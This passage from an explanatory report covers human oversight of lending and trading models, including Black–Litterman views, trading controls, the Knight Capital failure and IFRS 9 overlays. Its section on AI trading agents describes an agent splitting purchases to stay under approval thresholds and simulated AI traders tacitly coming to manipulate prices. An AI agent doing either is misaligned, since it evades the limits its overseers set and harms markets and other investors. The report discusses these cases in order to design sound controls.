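The results may differ from Lu and Zhang's because of the information the reviewers had. The Joint Research Centre's models used only facts that the professionals could also see, and nobody could phone an applicant or open a longer file. Lu and Zhang also found that explanations added nothing to the model's performance when the file was short. The European professionals were also playing an unfamiliar game and had no feedback on their choices. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to what an experienced loan officer can add after an interview. It is more relevant to a bank that makes someone approve the model's decisions without giving them extra information.

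In follow-up interviews, some of the professionals asked for clearer guidance on when to override a model. They also tended to put their employer's interests before their own view of what was fair. A bank that wants its reviewers to catch discrimination therefore needs to make that an explicit part of their job.

### Recording one's own view first

An officer who sees a PD of 8.2% before she opens the file may look for reasons to agree with it. If the figure is hidden until she has entered her own estimate, the lender has a record of what she thought before the model could influence her, and can later check whether changing her mind improved her decisions.

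She still has to combine the two estimates, which experts may do badly. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which AI predictions didn't improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own evidence.

A loan officer could make the same mistakes. Suppose she puts the bakery's PD at 10% because of its overdraft record. The model's 8.2% partly reflects the same record, so if she treats the two figures as separate warnings, she counts the overdraft twice. She would do better to start from the model's figure and adjust it only for facts the model lacks, such as the hospital's letter. The lender could ask her to list these facts when she enters her first estimate.

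Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless experts can learn to avoid these mistakes, it is usually better to give a case to either the radiologist or the AI alone than to a radiologist with AI assistance. For a lender, this would mean putting more effort into choosing which files to refer and less into designing the officer's screen.

In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, participants stated which characteristics they valued in an applicant before seeing any recommendations. This was a weaker version of recording one's view first, because the preferences were general. Every participant had to state them, so the experiment can't show whether doing so improved their decisions.

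### Planting known errors

A model that is usually right gives an officer little reason to stay alert. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* sets out a formal model in which people put in less effort as the AI improves, so a better AI can lead to worse joint decisions. If a lending model makes a clear mistake in one file out of 200, an officer who reviews 20 files a day will see about one such mistake every two weeks, and she could stop checking carefully long before anyone noticed.

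The lender can add files to the loan officer's queue for which it already knows the right answer. Airports do something similar when they project images of weapons onto the X-rays of harmless bags. The lender could take an old application from a firm that later repaid, replace its cash flow with another firm's, and see whether the officer notices that the figure doesn't match the accounts. This gives her practice at finding errors and lets the lender estimate how many she misses.

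The estimate will be rough. If she catches 14 of 20 planted errors, her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 88%. The lender can learn more by pooling a whole team's results, or by looking at which kinds of error people miss.

The planted errors also need to resemble the model's real ones. An officer who easily spots a bakery with a turnover of £4 billion may still miss a tax record the model has misread. She may also start overruling the model more often because she expects a test. The lender should therefore also count how often she overrules correct recommendations, or it may reward her for behaving like officer B.

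Officers should know that the lender plants errors, even if they don't know where. The lender must make sure that no test file can lead to a real loan or refusal. Planted errors test only whether officers notice a problem in the file. They can't measure the value of what officers learn by phone, because a test file has no real person to call.

### Limiting the workload

If an officer needs 20 minutes to review a long file carefully and five for a short one, she can get through 24 long files or 96 short ones in an eight-hour day. If a lender adds data and explanations to the files without reducing her workload, she may still review them as quickly as the short ones.

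Limiting the number of files each reviewer handles could reduce the tiredness that Chen and colleagues linked to worse results at a Chinese small-business lender. But the officers there also added less to profit when they showed signs of algorithm aversion, and an officer who distrusts the model might use the extra time to find more reasons to overrule it.

Pay may also matter. The officers' soft information was more valuable when the lender judged them on both the quantity and quality of the loans they approved. If a lender pays only for volume, an officer with fewer files has little reason to spend longer on each one. These results are correlations, so a lender that wants to find the right daily limit on files should vary the number at random and compare the decisions.

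### Showing conflicts or showing less

Wang, Zhang and Lu's results suggest drawing the officer's attention to contradictions in the model's rationale. Software could flag files in which inputs that normally move together, such as card payments and bank deposits, push the score in opposite directions. This would suit officers like those in Liu's study, who already investigated further when a figure stood out.

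The experiment on disagreement varied whether evaluators saw the rationale. It did not test software that marks contradictions in the rationale, so a lender would need to test such marks before relying on them. The marks would also miss errors that leave no contradiction. For example, if a broken data feed sets every firm's cash flow to zero, the model will produce a consistent rationale for refusing all of them.

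Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, instead show the officer less information. In their experiment, 150 loan specialists reviewed simplified versions of real applications to Home Credit and earned a 10-cent bonus for each correct decision. Some saw no AI score, some saw the full score, and the rest saw only whether the score was above or below a threshold of 30%, 50% or 70%.

The 50% threshold gave the most accurate decisions, as the researchers had predicted from their theory. Specialists who saw it were 4 percentage points more accurate and about 7% faster than those who saw the full score, and 6 percentage points more accurate than those without AI.

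People can decide better with less information, because a simpler signal leaves them less room to misjudge cases near a threshold. Suppose a model gives an applicant a 55% chance of repaying, and approving is the right choice whenever the chance is above 50%. An officer who is too sceptical of the model may see 55% and refuse. If the screen shows only "above 50%", she can't tell this applicant from one with a 95% chance, and she is more likely to approve both.

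The benefit varied between people. Men gained nearly four times as much from AI assistance as women, although both groups did equally well without it. Less experienced specialists also gained more than experienced ones. Dreyfuss and Hoong estimate that choosing the threshold for each person, based on past decisions, would raise accuracy by a further 2.5 points on average.

However, the specialists in this experiment had no useful information that the AI lacked. The simple signal worked by getting them to follow the model more closely, so we can infer little from the result about whether it would help an officer notice the model's mistakes. For the bakery, "above the cut-off" would hide how close the case was and which fact decided it. An officer with the hospital's letter needs to know both. A lender could use the simple signal for files where the officer has only the recorded data, and show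 the full calculation where she can find out more.

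## Combining human judgement with trading and portfolio models

A trading system can send thousands of orders in the twenty minutes a loan officer may spend on one file, so nobody can approve each order. A portfolio manager can still add her judgement to the forecasts before the system trades. Once it is trading, somebody has to limit what it can do and be ready to stop it. This takes quite different skills, and a person who is good at judging companies may not know when to disconnect a server.

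### Adding an investor's view to a forecast

Suppose a model forecasts that a share will return 4 percentage points more than a safe deposit over the next year, and the portfolio manager expects 8. If she enters only her own figure, she discards the model's estimate. The Black–Litterman method, which Fischer Black and Robert Litterman developed at Goldman Sachs around 1990, combines the two figures and gives more weight to the less uncertain one. The arithmetic is the same as for the priors on rare defaults, except that here the model provides the starting point and the expert's opinion is the new evidence.

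The starting point comes from market prices. As *Grounding Investor Views* (2026) explains, estimates based directly on past returns contain errors that make the resulting portfolio unstable. Black and Litterman work backwards from what investors already hold. If investors as a group hold sensible amounts of each asset, the returns they expect must be

Π = δΣw

Here w lists each asset's weight in the market, Σ describes how much returns vary and move together, and δ measures how much extra return investors want for taking risk. For a single stock, the formula multiplies δ by the covariance between the stock's return and the market's. With a δ of 2.5 and a covariance of 0.016, the implied return is 4%. A manager with no views of her own holds the market portfolio.

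She then states her views, which can be absolute ("this share will return 8%") or relative ("this bank's shares will beat that bank's by 2%"). *Enhancing Black-Litterman Portfolio via Hybrid Forecasting Model* (2025) sets out the three inputs. P shows which assets each view is about, Q holds the returns she expects, and Ω holds the variance of each view, which is its uncertainty squared. The combined forecast is

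μ = [(τΣ)⁻¹ + PᵀΩ⁻¹P]⁻¹ [(τΣ)⁻¹Π + PᵀΩ⁻¹Q]

where τ scales the uncertainty of the starting forecasts. For one share, this reduces to

combined return = (m/s² + v/u²) / (1/s² + 1/u²)

with m for the model's return, s for its uncertainty, v for the manager's view and u for the uncertainty of that view. If the model's 4% has an uncertainty of 2%, the result depends on how sure she is of her 8%:

| Uncertainty of her view | Weight of her view | Combined return | Uncertainty of the combined return |
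|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 20% | 4.8% | 1.8% |
| 2% | 50% | 6.0% | 1.4% |
| 1% | 80% | 7.2% | 0.9% |

For a single share with a fixed risk estimate, the ideal holding is proportional to the expected return. She would therefore hold 20% more of the share at an expected return of 4.8% than at the model's 4%, and 80% more at 7.2%.

The method leaves a much better record than most overrides of a loan model. A validator can remove the manager's view, recompute the portfolio and see exactly which trades came from her judgement. After a few years, he can add up what those trades earned. Credit2B's system did not save the equivalent information about its slider. The portfolio manager still has to write down why she expects 8%, because the figures don't show her reason.

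### Where overconfidence enters

The Black–Litterman calculation uses the manager's own estimate of how uncertain her views are, without checking it. Suppose her views are typically wrong by about four percentage points but she states an uncertainty of one. The combined return comes out at 7.2% instead of 4.8%, and she buys far too much of the share. The position also looks safer than it should, because the stated uncertainty of the combined return falls from 1.8 to 0.9 percentage points.

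A firm can hardly detect this from the share's performance. If the share's return typically varies by 20 percentage points a year, even a perfect forecast of its average return will miss the actual return by about 20 points. A manager whose forecast of the average is off by one point will miss by about 20.02 points, and one whose forecast is off by four points will miss by about 20.4. The firm would need roughly 5,700 unrelated one-year forecasts to tell the two managers apart with any confidence.

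The firm could instead borrow from Cooke's method and ask her for ranges on things it can check soon, such as next quarter's sales at the companies she follows. If those ranges prove far too narrow, the firm has good reason to question an uncertainty of 1% on a share, although she may be better or worse at predicting sales than share prices.

*A Geometric Approach To Asset Allocation With Investor Views* (2024) argues that a precise view isn't necessarily one the investor should trust. A firm's own model might forecast a return of 8%, give or take 1%, and still have a poor record. The paper suggests that the investor could base her confidence on how often that model has outperformed one built on analysts' estimates. The standard method has no separate input for this confidence, so a manager who wants to use it has to widen the view's uncertainty by hand or change the method.

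The person who sets τ also has a lot of influence, although τ looks like a technical detail. *Black-Litterman model with intuitionistic fuzzy posterior return* (2016) calls τ and the uncertainty of the views "very difficult to specify". *Grounding Investor Views* gives 0.01 to 0.05 as typical values for τ, while *Enhancing Black-Litterman Portfolio via Hybrid Forecasting Model* uses 0.002. For a share whose return varies by 20 percentage points a year, and a view of 8% with an uncertainty of 4%, the choice has this effect:

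| τ | Uncertainty of the model's 4% | Combined return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.9% | 4.2% |
| 0.01 | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| 0.05 | 4.5% | 6.2% |

Some users avoid the problem by setting the uncertainty of each view equal to the model's own. For one share, τ then no longer matters, and the combined forecast is halfway between the manager's and the model's, here 6%. But the firm no longer records how sure the manager was, so a hunch gets the same weight as a view based on six months of research.

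### What stock analysts add to a machine's forecast

Before deciding how much weight to give a human view, a firm wants to know whether to include it at all. In *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2024) studied this question using the forecasts that stock analysts publish for the companies they follow. They trained an "AI analyst" on company disclosures, industry trends and economic indicators, and compared its forecasts with the analysts'. They then added the analysts' forecasts to the model's inputs and retrained it.

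The AI analyst beat most human analysts. IR Impact's *From man versus machine to man plus machine* (2023), an article by the researchers that appeared before the final paper, reports that the combined model outperformed 57.8% of the analysts' forecasts and did better than the AI alone in most years. If the two sets of forecasts had been equally good, the figure would have been around 50%, so the combined model had a clear but modest lead over the analysts.

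The analysts may have helped most by reducing large errors, which a count of wins doesn't show. Cao and colleagues report that combining the analysts with the model substantially reduced extreme errors. These errors matter in a portfolio because a system that invests in proportion to its forecasts takes its largest positions where the forecasts are most extreme. If a model forecasts a 60% return for a company whose main product has just failed, the resulting loss can exceed the losses from dozens of small errors.

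In this design, the analyst's forecast is one more input rather than an override, and the model learns from past results how much weight to give it. This avoids the errors the radiologists made when they combined a prediction with their own evidence. It also measures the analysts' contribution fairly directly, since the main difference between the two models is whether they include the human forecasts. A firm that repeats the test must give the model all the public news that was available when the analysts published. Otherwise, an analyst who writes the day after a profit warning will seem to have special insight.

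People did better than the AI where institutional knowledge was crucial, as with companies in financial distress or with many intangible assets, such as brands and patents, while the AI did better where information was transparent but plentiful. In an earlier version from 2022, Cao and colleagues also found that people had the advantage with complex firms. This seems to contradict the car-loan trial, where the machine's lead grew with complexity. But the underwriters may have had no information about complex car loans that the machine lacked, whereas an analyst who has followed a drug company for ten years may well know something about its research that isn't in the model's data.

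The analysts whose employers had built up AI capabilities caught up with the machine once "alternative data", such as card payments or satellite images, became available. Some of the machine's earlier lead therefore came from having better tools.

These results were published in 2024 and come from models older than today's language models. Current systems can read a company's patents and the transcripts of its meetings with investors, so they may now have some of the knowledge that used to give people an advantage. They still can't use what an analyst learns in a private conversation, though the law also limits what analysts may trade on.

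In some newer research, a model supplies the views in the Black–Litterman formula instead of the investor. *LLM-Enhanced Black-Litterman Portfolio Optimization* (2025) prompts language models several times for each asset's expected average daily return and uses the answers as views, each with a confidence level. Even if such a portfolio does well, its results don't show whether a person could have improved it.

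The confidence level is a weak point here too. If a firm set it by how closely a language model's answers agreed, a model that answered "8%" thirty times would get nearly all the weight. But all thirty answers can share the same mistake, so their agreement shows only that the model is consistent.

### Developing trading signals with a language model

An analyst can also work with a language model earlier, when the firm is still looking for something to trade on. Traders call a useful trading signal an "alpha". It is usually a formula that scores shares by how well they should do. An analyst might believe that a share that falls when few people are trading tends to recover, because the fall probably doesn't reflect real news. A simple version of her formula would be

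score = −(past week's return) / (past week's trading volume ÷ normal volume)

A share that fell 4% on half its normal volume scores 8, and one that fell 4% on twice its normal volume scores 2. The system buys the shares with high scores.

Traditionally, researchers either write such formulas by hand or use software to search for them, for example by mixing and mutating existing formulas and keeping those that work. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Alpha-GPT*, argue that both approaches are bad at putting a researcher's ideas into practice. In their system, a language model interprets the researcher's idea and produces formulas, which the researcher and the model then refine together. Yuan, Wang and Guo (2024), in *Alpha-GPT 2.0*, extend this approach to the later stages of modelling and analysis.

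Wang and colleagues present experiments to show that their system finds effective signals, and Yuan and colleagues argue that including researchers makes the work more efficient and precise. A good signal from such a system could have come from the analyst's idea, but it could also have come from the language model's knowledge of published signals or from the number of formulas tried. To find out what the analyst contributed, a firm would have to compare at least these four arrangements, with the same number of attempts for each:

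| Who proposes the ideas | Who writes the formulas |
|---|---|
| Analyst | Analyst, with ordinary tools |
| Language model | Language model |
| Someone with no knowledge of markets | Language model |
| Analyst | Language model |

The difference between the last row and the second shows what the analyst's ideas add to the machine. The third row is a useful check, because any outside prompt might lead the language model to produce more varied formulas. If a layperson's ideas work as well as the analyst's, the improvement doesn't come from her expertise.

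The number of attempts matters because some worthless signals look good by luck. Investors often judge a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, which is its yearly return above the safe rate divided by how much that return varies. If a system tries 1,000 worthless signals on five years of data, the best one will have a Sharpe ratio of about 1.45 on average, which would be a strong result for many funds. An analyst who looks at the results and asks for another round of variations adds to the number of attempts, perhaps without noticing. The language model can also produce a plausible economic story for whichever formula scored best.

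A test on old data may also overstate a language model's skill, because its training data may include reports of which companies did well in those years, just as the model behind JevRisk may have been trained on the Home Credit data. A fair comparison uses only market data from after the model's training ended, which may leave just a few months.

An analyst can make the process more robust by rejecting signals that can't work in practice, such as one that relies on buying shares that hardly anyone is selling. Her firm should ask her to write down why a signal ought to work before she sees its results, because afterwards she may just be explaining luck.

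### Controlling a system that nobody can approve order by order

When a signal goes into live trading, people have to make most of their decisions in advance. The main controls are:

| Control | What it does | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Runs a new system with small trades before larger ones | When to expand and when to turn back |
| Pre-trade limits | Block an order before it leaves the firm | The largest order, the acceptable price range and the greatest total exposure |
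| Live monitoring | Shows positions and warns of unusual ones | Which warnings matter and who responds |
| Kill switch | Cancels open orders and stops new ones | When to use it, unless it works automatically |

Limits on single orders aren't enough. A faulty system with a limit of £50,000 per order can still buy £50 million of shares with a thousand orders. So the firm also needs a limit on the total, including orders it has sent that haven't yet been filled. Setting the limits takes some judgement. If the total limit is too low, it will block legitimate trades on busy days and staff will want it raised, but if it is too high, the firm could fail before reaching it.

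A kill switch can also cost money when it works. Suppose a system has bought £10 million of shares and is about to sell futures to hedge them. If someone stops it at that moment, the firm is left with unhedged shares and loses money if the market falls. Staff who expect to have to explain such a loss to their boss may wait for more evidence before using the switch, and the losses from a real fault can grow very quickly while they wait.

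The firm therefore has to decide beforehand who may stop a system and under what conditions. That person shouldn't need permission from the trader running the strategy, who may be hoping prices will recover. She also needs to know she won't be punished for a reasonable false alarm.

### The Knight Capital failure

On 1 August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a fault that lasted about 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gave a detailed account in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

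Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its systems, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. SMARS still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter had once stopped Power Peg when a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

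In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a new programme for small investors' orders at the New York Stock Exchange. Its new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting attached to an order, that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight meant to delete the old function at the same time. What followed took less than a week:

| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| From 27 July | Knight installs the new code on a few servers at a time. A technician misses one of the eight, and nobody checks his work. |
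| 1 August, about 8:01 a.m. | An internal system starts sending e-mails that mention SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sends 97 before the market opens. |
| 9:30 a.m. | The market opens. The eighth server keeps sending orders for trades that it has already completed. Senior staff see a large position building up. |
| During the 45 minutes | Technology staff look for the fault while the system continues to trade. They remove the new code from the seven servers where it works, and those servers start to fail in the same way. |

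SMARS made about 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and had sold another $3.15 billion it didn't own. The final loss was about $10 million per minute of the fault. The fault also distorted prices for other investors. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading and the price moved by more than 10%.

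Staff had an hour and a half to act on the e-mails, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. Nobody used them to find the fault after the market opened either.

Knight's staff saw the position building up but had trouble interpreting it. Their monitoring screen gave no automatic warnings and didn't show the limits, so they had to know them by heart. When trading was heavy, the screen fell behind and showed wrong figures just when staff needed them. The unwanted shares appeared in an account that held positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the new ones came from.

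That account had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected it to anything that could stop an order. If the position grew at a steady pace, it passed $2 million in less than a second, too fast for a person to stop it there, however good the screen. But at the same steady pace, someone who disconnected SMARS after five minutes would still have prevented almost 90% of the unwanted trades.

Removing the new code made things worse because only that code had kept the old function from running on those seven servers. It was still a sensible first guess, since the system had failed on the day of a change. The staff needed a rule to disconnect the system first and look for the cause afterwards. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures to guide them through a serious incident and that they needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

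Requiring a person to approve large orders wouldn't have helped, because the average trade was for about 100 shares and each one looked harmless. Knight also had several checks on orders before they reached SMARS, but none that compared what went into SMARS with what came out. Such a check would have revealed the fault almost at once, since 212 orders went in and millions came out.

Even the staged release gave little protection, because staging works only if each stage includes some live trading. Knight installed the new code over several days, but the exchange's programme didn't begin until 1 August, so the code handled its first real orders on all the servers at once.

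The simplest remedies were human checks made while staff still had time to think. The SEC said that a second technician could have noticed the missed server, and that a retest in 2005 could have revealed the missing counter. Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its desks used leftover test data to quote prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that problem but did not consider whether its other systems could send bad orders. It already had an automatic shutdown elsewhere in the firm for certain strategies that exceeded their loss limits.

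In March 2012 Knight's chief executive signed the yearly certificate that US rules require, after eight senior employees had vouched for their own areas. He didn't notice that it mistakenly stated only that Knight had "processes" for complying. None of the reviews behind the certificate had considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned.

### Rules and findings on automated trading

Knight broke a fairly new rule, the market access rule (Rule 15c3-5), which the SEC had adopted in 2010. It requires brokers with direct access to a market to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. Brokers must also keep a written description of the controls, review them regularly and have the chief executive certify them every year. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the agency's first case under the rule. The penalty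 was less than 3% of what Knight lost from the fault, so the loss gave other brokers a much stronger reason than the penalty did to improve their controls.

In the UK, firms must follow RTS 6, a technical standard that came from the EU's rules for financial markets. They must assess themselves against it, test that their algorithms work properly with each trading venue, and make sure that compliance staff understand at least in general terms how the algorithms operate. The EU's original text also requires firms to have a kill switch that can cancel all their open orders at once.

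The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money. All ten had adequate pre-trade controls. Many applied them on their own servers at the last step, so an order that broke a limit couldn't leave the firm. Knight had no adequate check at that step. Firms released new algorithms slowly and sent small pilot trades into the live market, then studied the results closely. Many also gave an established algorithm a full review before using it in a new market.

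The weaknesses were mostly about people. At some firms:

- Nobody had clearly defined who was responsible for the controls before and after a trade.
- The list of algorithms didn't show who was allowed to operate each one.
- Compliance staff knew too little about the technology to challenge the traders.
- A small number of employees had to investigate a large number of alerts about possible market abuse.
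- Firms that used algorithms from outside suppliers didn't properly understand how the suppliers had developed them.

If nobody is responsible for a limit, it may work for years and then turn out to be far too high because the firm's trading has changed. It is also unclear who may raise it when trading is busy. The FCA's sample of ten firms is small, and the regulator worked largely from the firms' own assessments and supporting documents, so it may have missed problems they hadn't noticed. According to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the FCA asked two of the ten for attestations, which are formal confirmations that a firm will make the required improvements.

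### AI agents in trading

These controls assume that a firm knows roughly what its algorithm is meant to do. An AI agent that plans its own steps is harder to test, because it may respond to new situations in ways no one has tested. The 2026 UK survey showed that few firms have gone that far. In *Agents of change*, a Bank of England speech, Sarah Breeden (2026) said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. She thought it unlikely that firms could rely on a human in the loop for everything an agent does.

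The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates financial regulators internationally. Its non-binding draft guidelines of June 2026 propose limits on what AI agents may do and human approval for high-risk actions, such as transactions above a set size, according to a Reuters report carried by TechCentral, *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026). Knight's experience suggests that the threshold should also apply to the running total. Otherwise, an agent allowed to spend £10,000 without approval could make a thousand purchases of £9,000, either through a fault or because that is the fastest way to complete its task.

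Limits inside individual firms also do little to stop agents at many firms from making the same trade at once. If twenty firms each allow an agent to sell £50 million of shares, and all twenty agents react to the same news in the same way, they can sell £1 billion within minutes without any firm exceeding its limit. Breeden raised the possibility of circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading across a whole market. The Bank of England is also working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements on simulations to study which features of agents lead them to trade as a herd.

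Agents might also manipulate prices without being told to. 凤凰网 describes a simulation by researchers at the Wharton business school in which AI trading programs never communicated, but could gradually come to manipulate prices by reacting to one another's trades. A compliance officer would find no messages between them and would have to look for patterns in the prices and trades, but one firm usually sees only its own side of these. A simulation can't show how often this happens in real markets, where human traders and many other kinds of program also take part.

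Shared suppliers create another link between firms. In the UK survey, three companies accounted for 79% of the relationships firms reported with cloud and computing providers. 凤凰网 notes that a bad software update could affect several trading firms at once. A firm's kill switch should therefore not depend on the same supplier as the agent it is supposed to stop.

UK officials haven't so far called for separate rules. Jonathan Hall, an outgoing member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, argued in November 2026 that delegating work to an agent with different aims is an old problem, and that firms should tackle it through governance, transparency and accountability, according to Legal 500. But the FCA plans to extend its rules on reporting major incidents to serious AI failures and near-misses. Such a report might have covered Knight's mishap with the test data, which happened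 ten months before the failure that nearly destroyed the firm.

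## Adjusting model results when conditions change

A learned model can start making bad predictions even when its software works correctly, because its weights describe how inputs and outcomes were related in the past, and that relationship can change.

In an invented example, a bank fits a default model to data from 15 ordinary years. The model predicts that 2% of borrowers will default when unemployment is 4%, and each extra point of unemployment adds half a percentage point. If unemployment jumps to 10%, the model predicts 5%. But in the pandemic, governments paid people who couldn't work, and banks granted payment holidays, which let borrowers skip instalments without going into arrears. If only 1.5% of borrowers default as a result, the prediction is more than three times the actual rate.

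A year later the same support can cause the opposite error. Borrowers who skipped payments have clean records, so their credit scores overstate how likely they are to repay. If the bank refits the model on these data, the estimated effect of unemployment on defaults will be very small, and the model will predict too few defaults in the next recession without such support. Saporta (2021), in *Thematic feedback from the 2020/2021 round of written auditor reporting*, warned UK banks about this on behalf of the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises them. Some banks had put off refitting to keep the distorted data out, which left them with a backlog of models built on data several years old.

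### Car loans in the pandemic

The randomised car-loan trial that the automated system won took place before the pandemic. *When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025) examines what happened when the pandemic arrived. It is a working paper, and some of its results have changed between drafts.

US lenders that bundle car loans into securities for public sale must report details of every loan, including whether a machine or a person underwrote it. Khoei used 4.45 million of these loans, all for new cars, from 2018 to 2022. Lenders tend to let the machine approve the safer applicants, so simply comparing machine-underwritten loans with the rest would mislead. But the chance of a machine decision jumped at a credit score of 720 at Nissan's finance company, and at 660 and 700 at Volkswagen's. Borrowers with scores of 719 and 721 are nearly alike, so a difference in their defaults may come from whether a machine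 or a person underwrote the loan. Khoei measured this difference before and after the pandemic began, using about 180,000 loans within 20 points of a cut-off.

A second comparison covered whole lenders. It set those that relied almost entirely on machines, such as Ford Credit and Capital One, against those that used both machines and people. In both comparisons, machine underwriting got worse relative to the alternative:

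| Default within | Relative rise for machine-underwritten loans near the cut-offs | Average default rate near the cut-offs | Relative rise at fully automated lenders | Average default rate at all lenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 3.6 points | 0.3% | 1.2 points | 1.2% |
| 24 months | 9.1 points | 1.4% | 1.9 points | 2.9% |
| 36 months | 14.3 points | 2.7% | 2.6 points | 4.7% |

Before the pandemic, Khoei found no clear difference between machines and people near the cut-offs. The 14.3-point rise afterwards looks very large compared with average default rates, partly because of the method. Once Khoei allowed for other differences, crossing a cut-off after the pandemic began raised the chance of a machine decision by only about 5.6 percentage points. Dividing the gap in defaults between the two sides, roughly 0.8 points, by 5.6% gives the 14.3 points. The division also magnifies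 any error, so the true figure could plausibly be between about 2.5 and 26 points. The estimate applies only to borrowers whose side of the cut-off determined whether a machine or a person underwrote them. The 12-month estimate could be due to chance.

Comparing whole lenders gives more believable figures, but they could have another explanation. Before the pandemic, 2.5% of loans at the mixed lenders defaulted within a year, compared with 0.4% at the fully automated ones. If support payments had halved both rates, the mixed lenders' rate would have fallen by 1.25 points and the automated lenders' by 0.2. Compared with the mixed lenders, the automated lenders would then seem to have worsened by about one point, even though fewer of their borrowers defaulted. This is close to Khoei's 1.2 points, and defaults in the sample did fall after the pandemic began. Khoei compared borrowers with similar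 credit scores and incomes, which should remove some of this effect, but perhaps not all. Something similar may have happened near the cut-offs, where loans on the automated side were also safer to begin with.

The same doubt applies to the finding that fully automated lenders did worst with riskier borrowers. At these lenders, the relative rise in 12-month defaults was 2.6 points larger for borrowers with below-median credit scores than for the rest, and 0.8 points larger for those with below-median incomes. These borrowers were more likely to lose their jobs, so a model fitted to calmer years may well have misjudged them. But support payments could also prevent the most defaults among them.

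Khoei attributes the gap in defaults to people reacting sooner than models. Near the cut-offs, machine-underwritten loans became larger relative to the car's value and carried higher interest than those underwritten by people. Khoei infers that underwriters discounted inflated credit scores and expected layoffs in the industries hardest hit by the pandemic. This is plausible, but the data include each loan's terms but not the underwriter's reasons. Higher interest can also cause defaults. In *The Marginal Propensity to Default on Auto Loans*, written with David Sovich and Morteza Momeni, Khoei found that an extra percentage point of interest raised the default rate by 0.41 points. Rates at fully automated lenders rose by about 0.4 points relative to mixed lenders, so higher interest would explain only a small part of the gap.

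The July 2025 draft of *When Models Fail* reports that machines outperformed people before the pandemic and that loan terms didn't change afterwards. The September draft finds "no clear difference" in performance before the pandemic, and attributes the machines' later decline relative to people partly to a change in loan terms. Both drafts find that decline, so it looks better supported than the explanations for it.

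The gap near the cut-offs narrowed over the following three years, which Khoei attributes to lenders updating their models with newer data. In the meantime, lenders that used both methods moved only about 2.6% of their loans from machines to people, according to Khoei, probably because they couldn't quickly hire and train more underwriters. A lender that wants human judgement in a crisis therefore needs to keep enough underwriters in quiet years, when they may look like an unnecessary expense.

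### Adding an overlay step by step

Underwriters can tighten the terms of new loans, but a bank also has to decide how much to set aside for losses on the loans it has already made. These provisions reduce its profit immediately. Under IFRS 9, the accounting standard that banks in the EU and UK follow, a bank must make provisions before a borrower defaults. For a healthy loan (Stage 1), the provision covers expected losses from defaults in the next 12 months. Once the risk has risen significantly (Stage 2), it covers expected losses over the loan's remaining life. The US standard, CECL, requires provisions for expected losses over the whole life of every loan from the start. US banks also adjust their models' results using judgement, usually under the name "qualitative factors".

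Suppose a bank has lent £1 billion to food businesses, and its model predicts a loss of 2.0%, or £20 million. Energy prices then double. The bank could add an overlay as follows:

1. Identify the gap. The model has no input for energy prices, and its data contain no comparable jump. A quarter of the loans, £250 million, went to bakeries and other firms with large energy bills.
2. Estimate its size. An analyst recalculates these firms' accounts with the higher bills and finds that their expected loss rises from 2% to 4%. That adds £5 million, or 0.5 points on the whole portfolio.
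3. Approve it. A committee with members from lending, risk and finance questions the estimate, and someone who didn't produce it checks the calculation.
4. Record it. The bank keeps the model's £20 million and the overlay's £5 million as separate figures, along with the reason, the method and the names of the people who approved it.
5. Set an end date. The overlay expires after a year unless the committee renews it. The committee also says what would make it unnecessary, such as new accounts that already include the higher bills.
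6. Compare it with outcomes. A year later, the loss turns out to be 2.2%, or £22 million.

The overlay prevented a £2 million shortfall but led the bank to set aside £3 million too much, so the adjusted estimate was less accurate than the model's. An overlay brings the estimate closer to the actual loss only if it is less than twice the model's shortfall, which here means less than £4 million. The bank may prefer a surplus to a shortfall, but IFRS 9 requires an unbiased estimate, so a wish to be safe doesn't justify an overlay.

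One year's result is also a poor test of the committee's judgement. Another bank might estimate the same 2.5% because it sees a one-in-four chance of a 4.0% loss and a three-in-four chance of a 2.0% loss. Its estimate could be right on average and still look too high in most years. To judge its experts, a bank has to compare many overlays with actual losses.

### Where the procedure breaks down

The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, asked 51 of them in 2022 and again in 2023 how they accounted for new risks such as energy shortages and political conflict. The ECB's *IFRS 9 overlays and model improvements for novel risks* (2024) reported problems at almost every step of this process.

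Depending on the risk, between 2% and 30% of the banks ignored the gap or called it immaterial without proper analysis. A bank can notice such gaps by giving each model operating boundaries, the range of economic conditions in which it expects the model to be reliable. In a later PRA letter, *Thematic feedback on accounting for IFRS 9 expected credit losses (ECL)*, Bailey (2025) reports that the better UK banks set boundaries for all new models and check current and forecast conditions against them, while others have no such process. Boundaries would flag unemployment of 10% if the model's data stopped at 8%, but not unemployment of 6% in a year when support payments had changed its effect, so somebody still has to ask whether unemployment affects losses as it did before.

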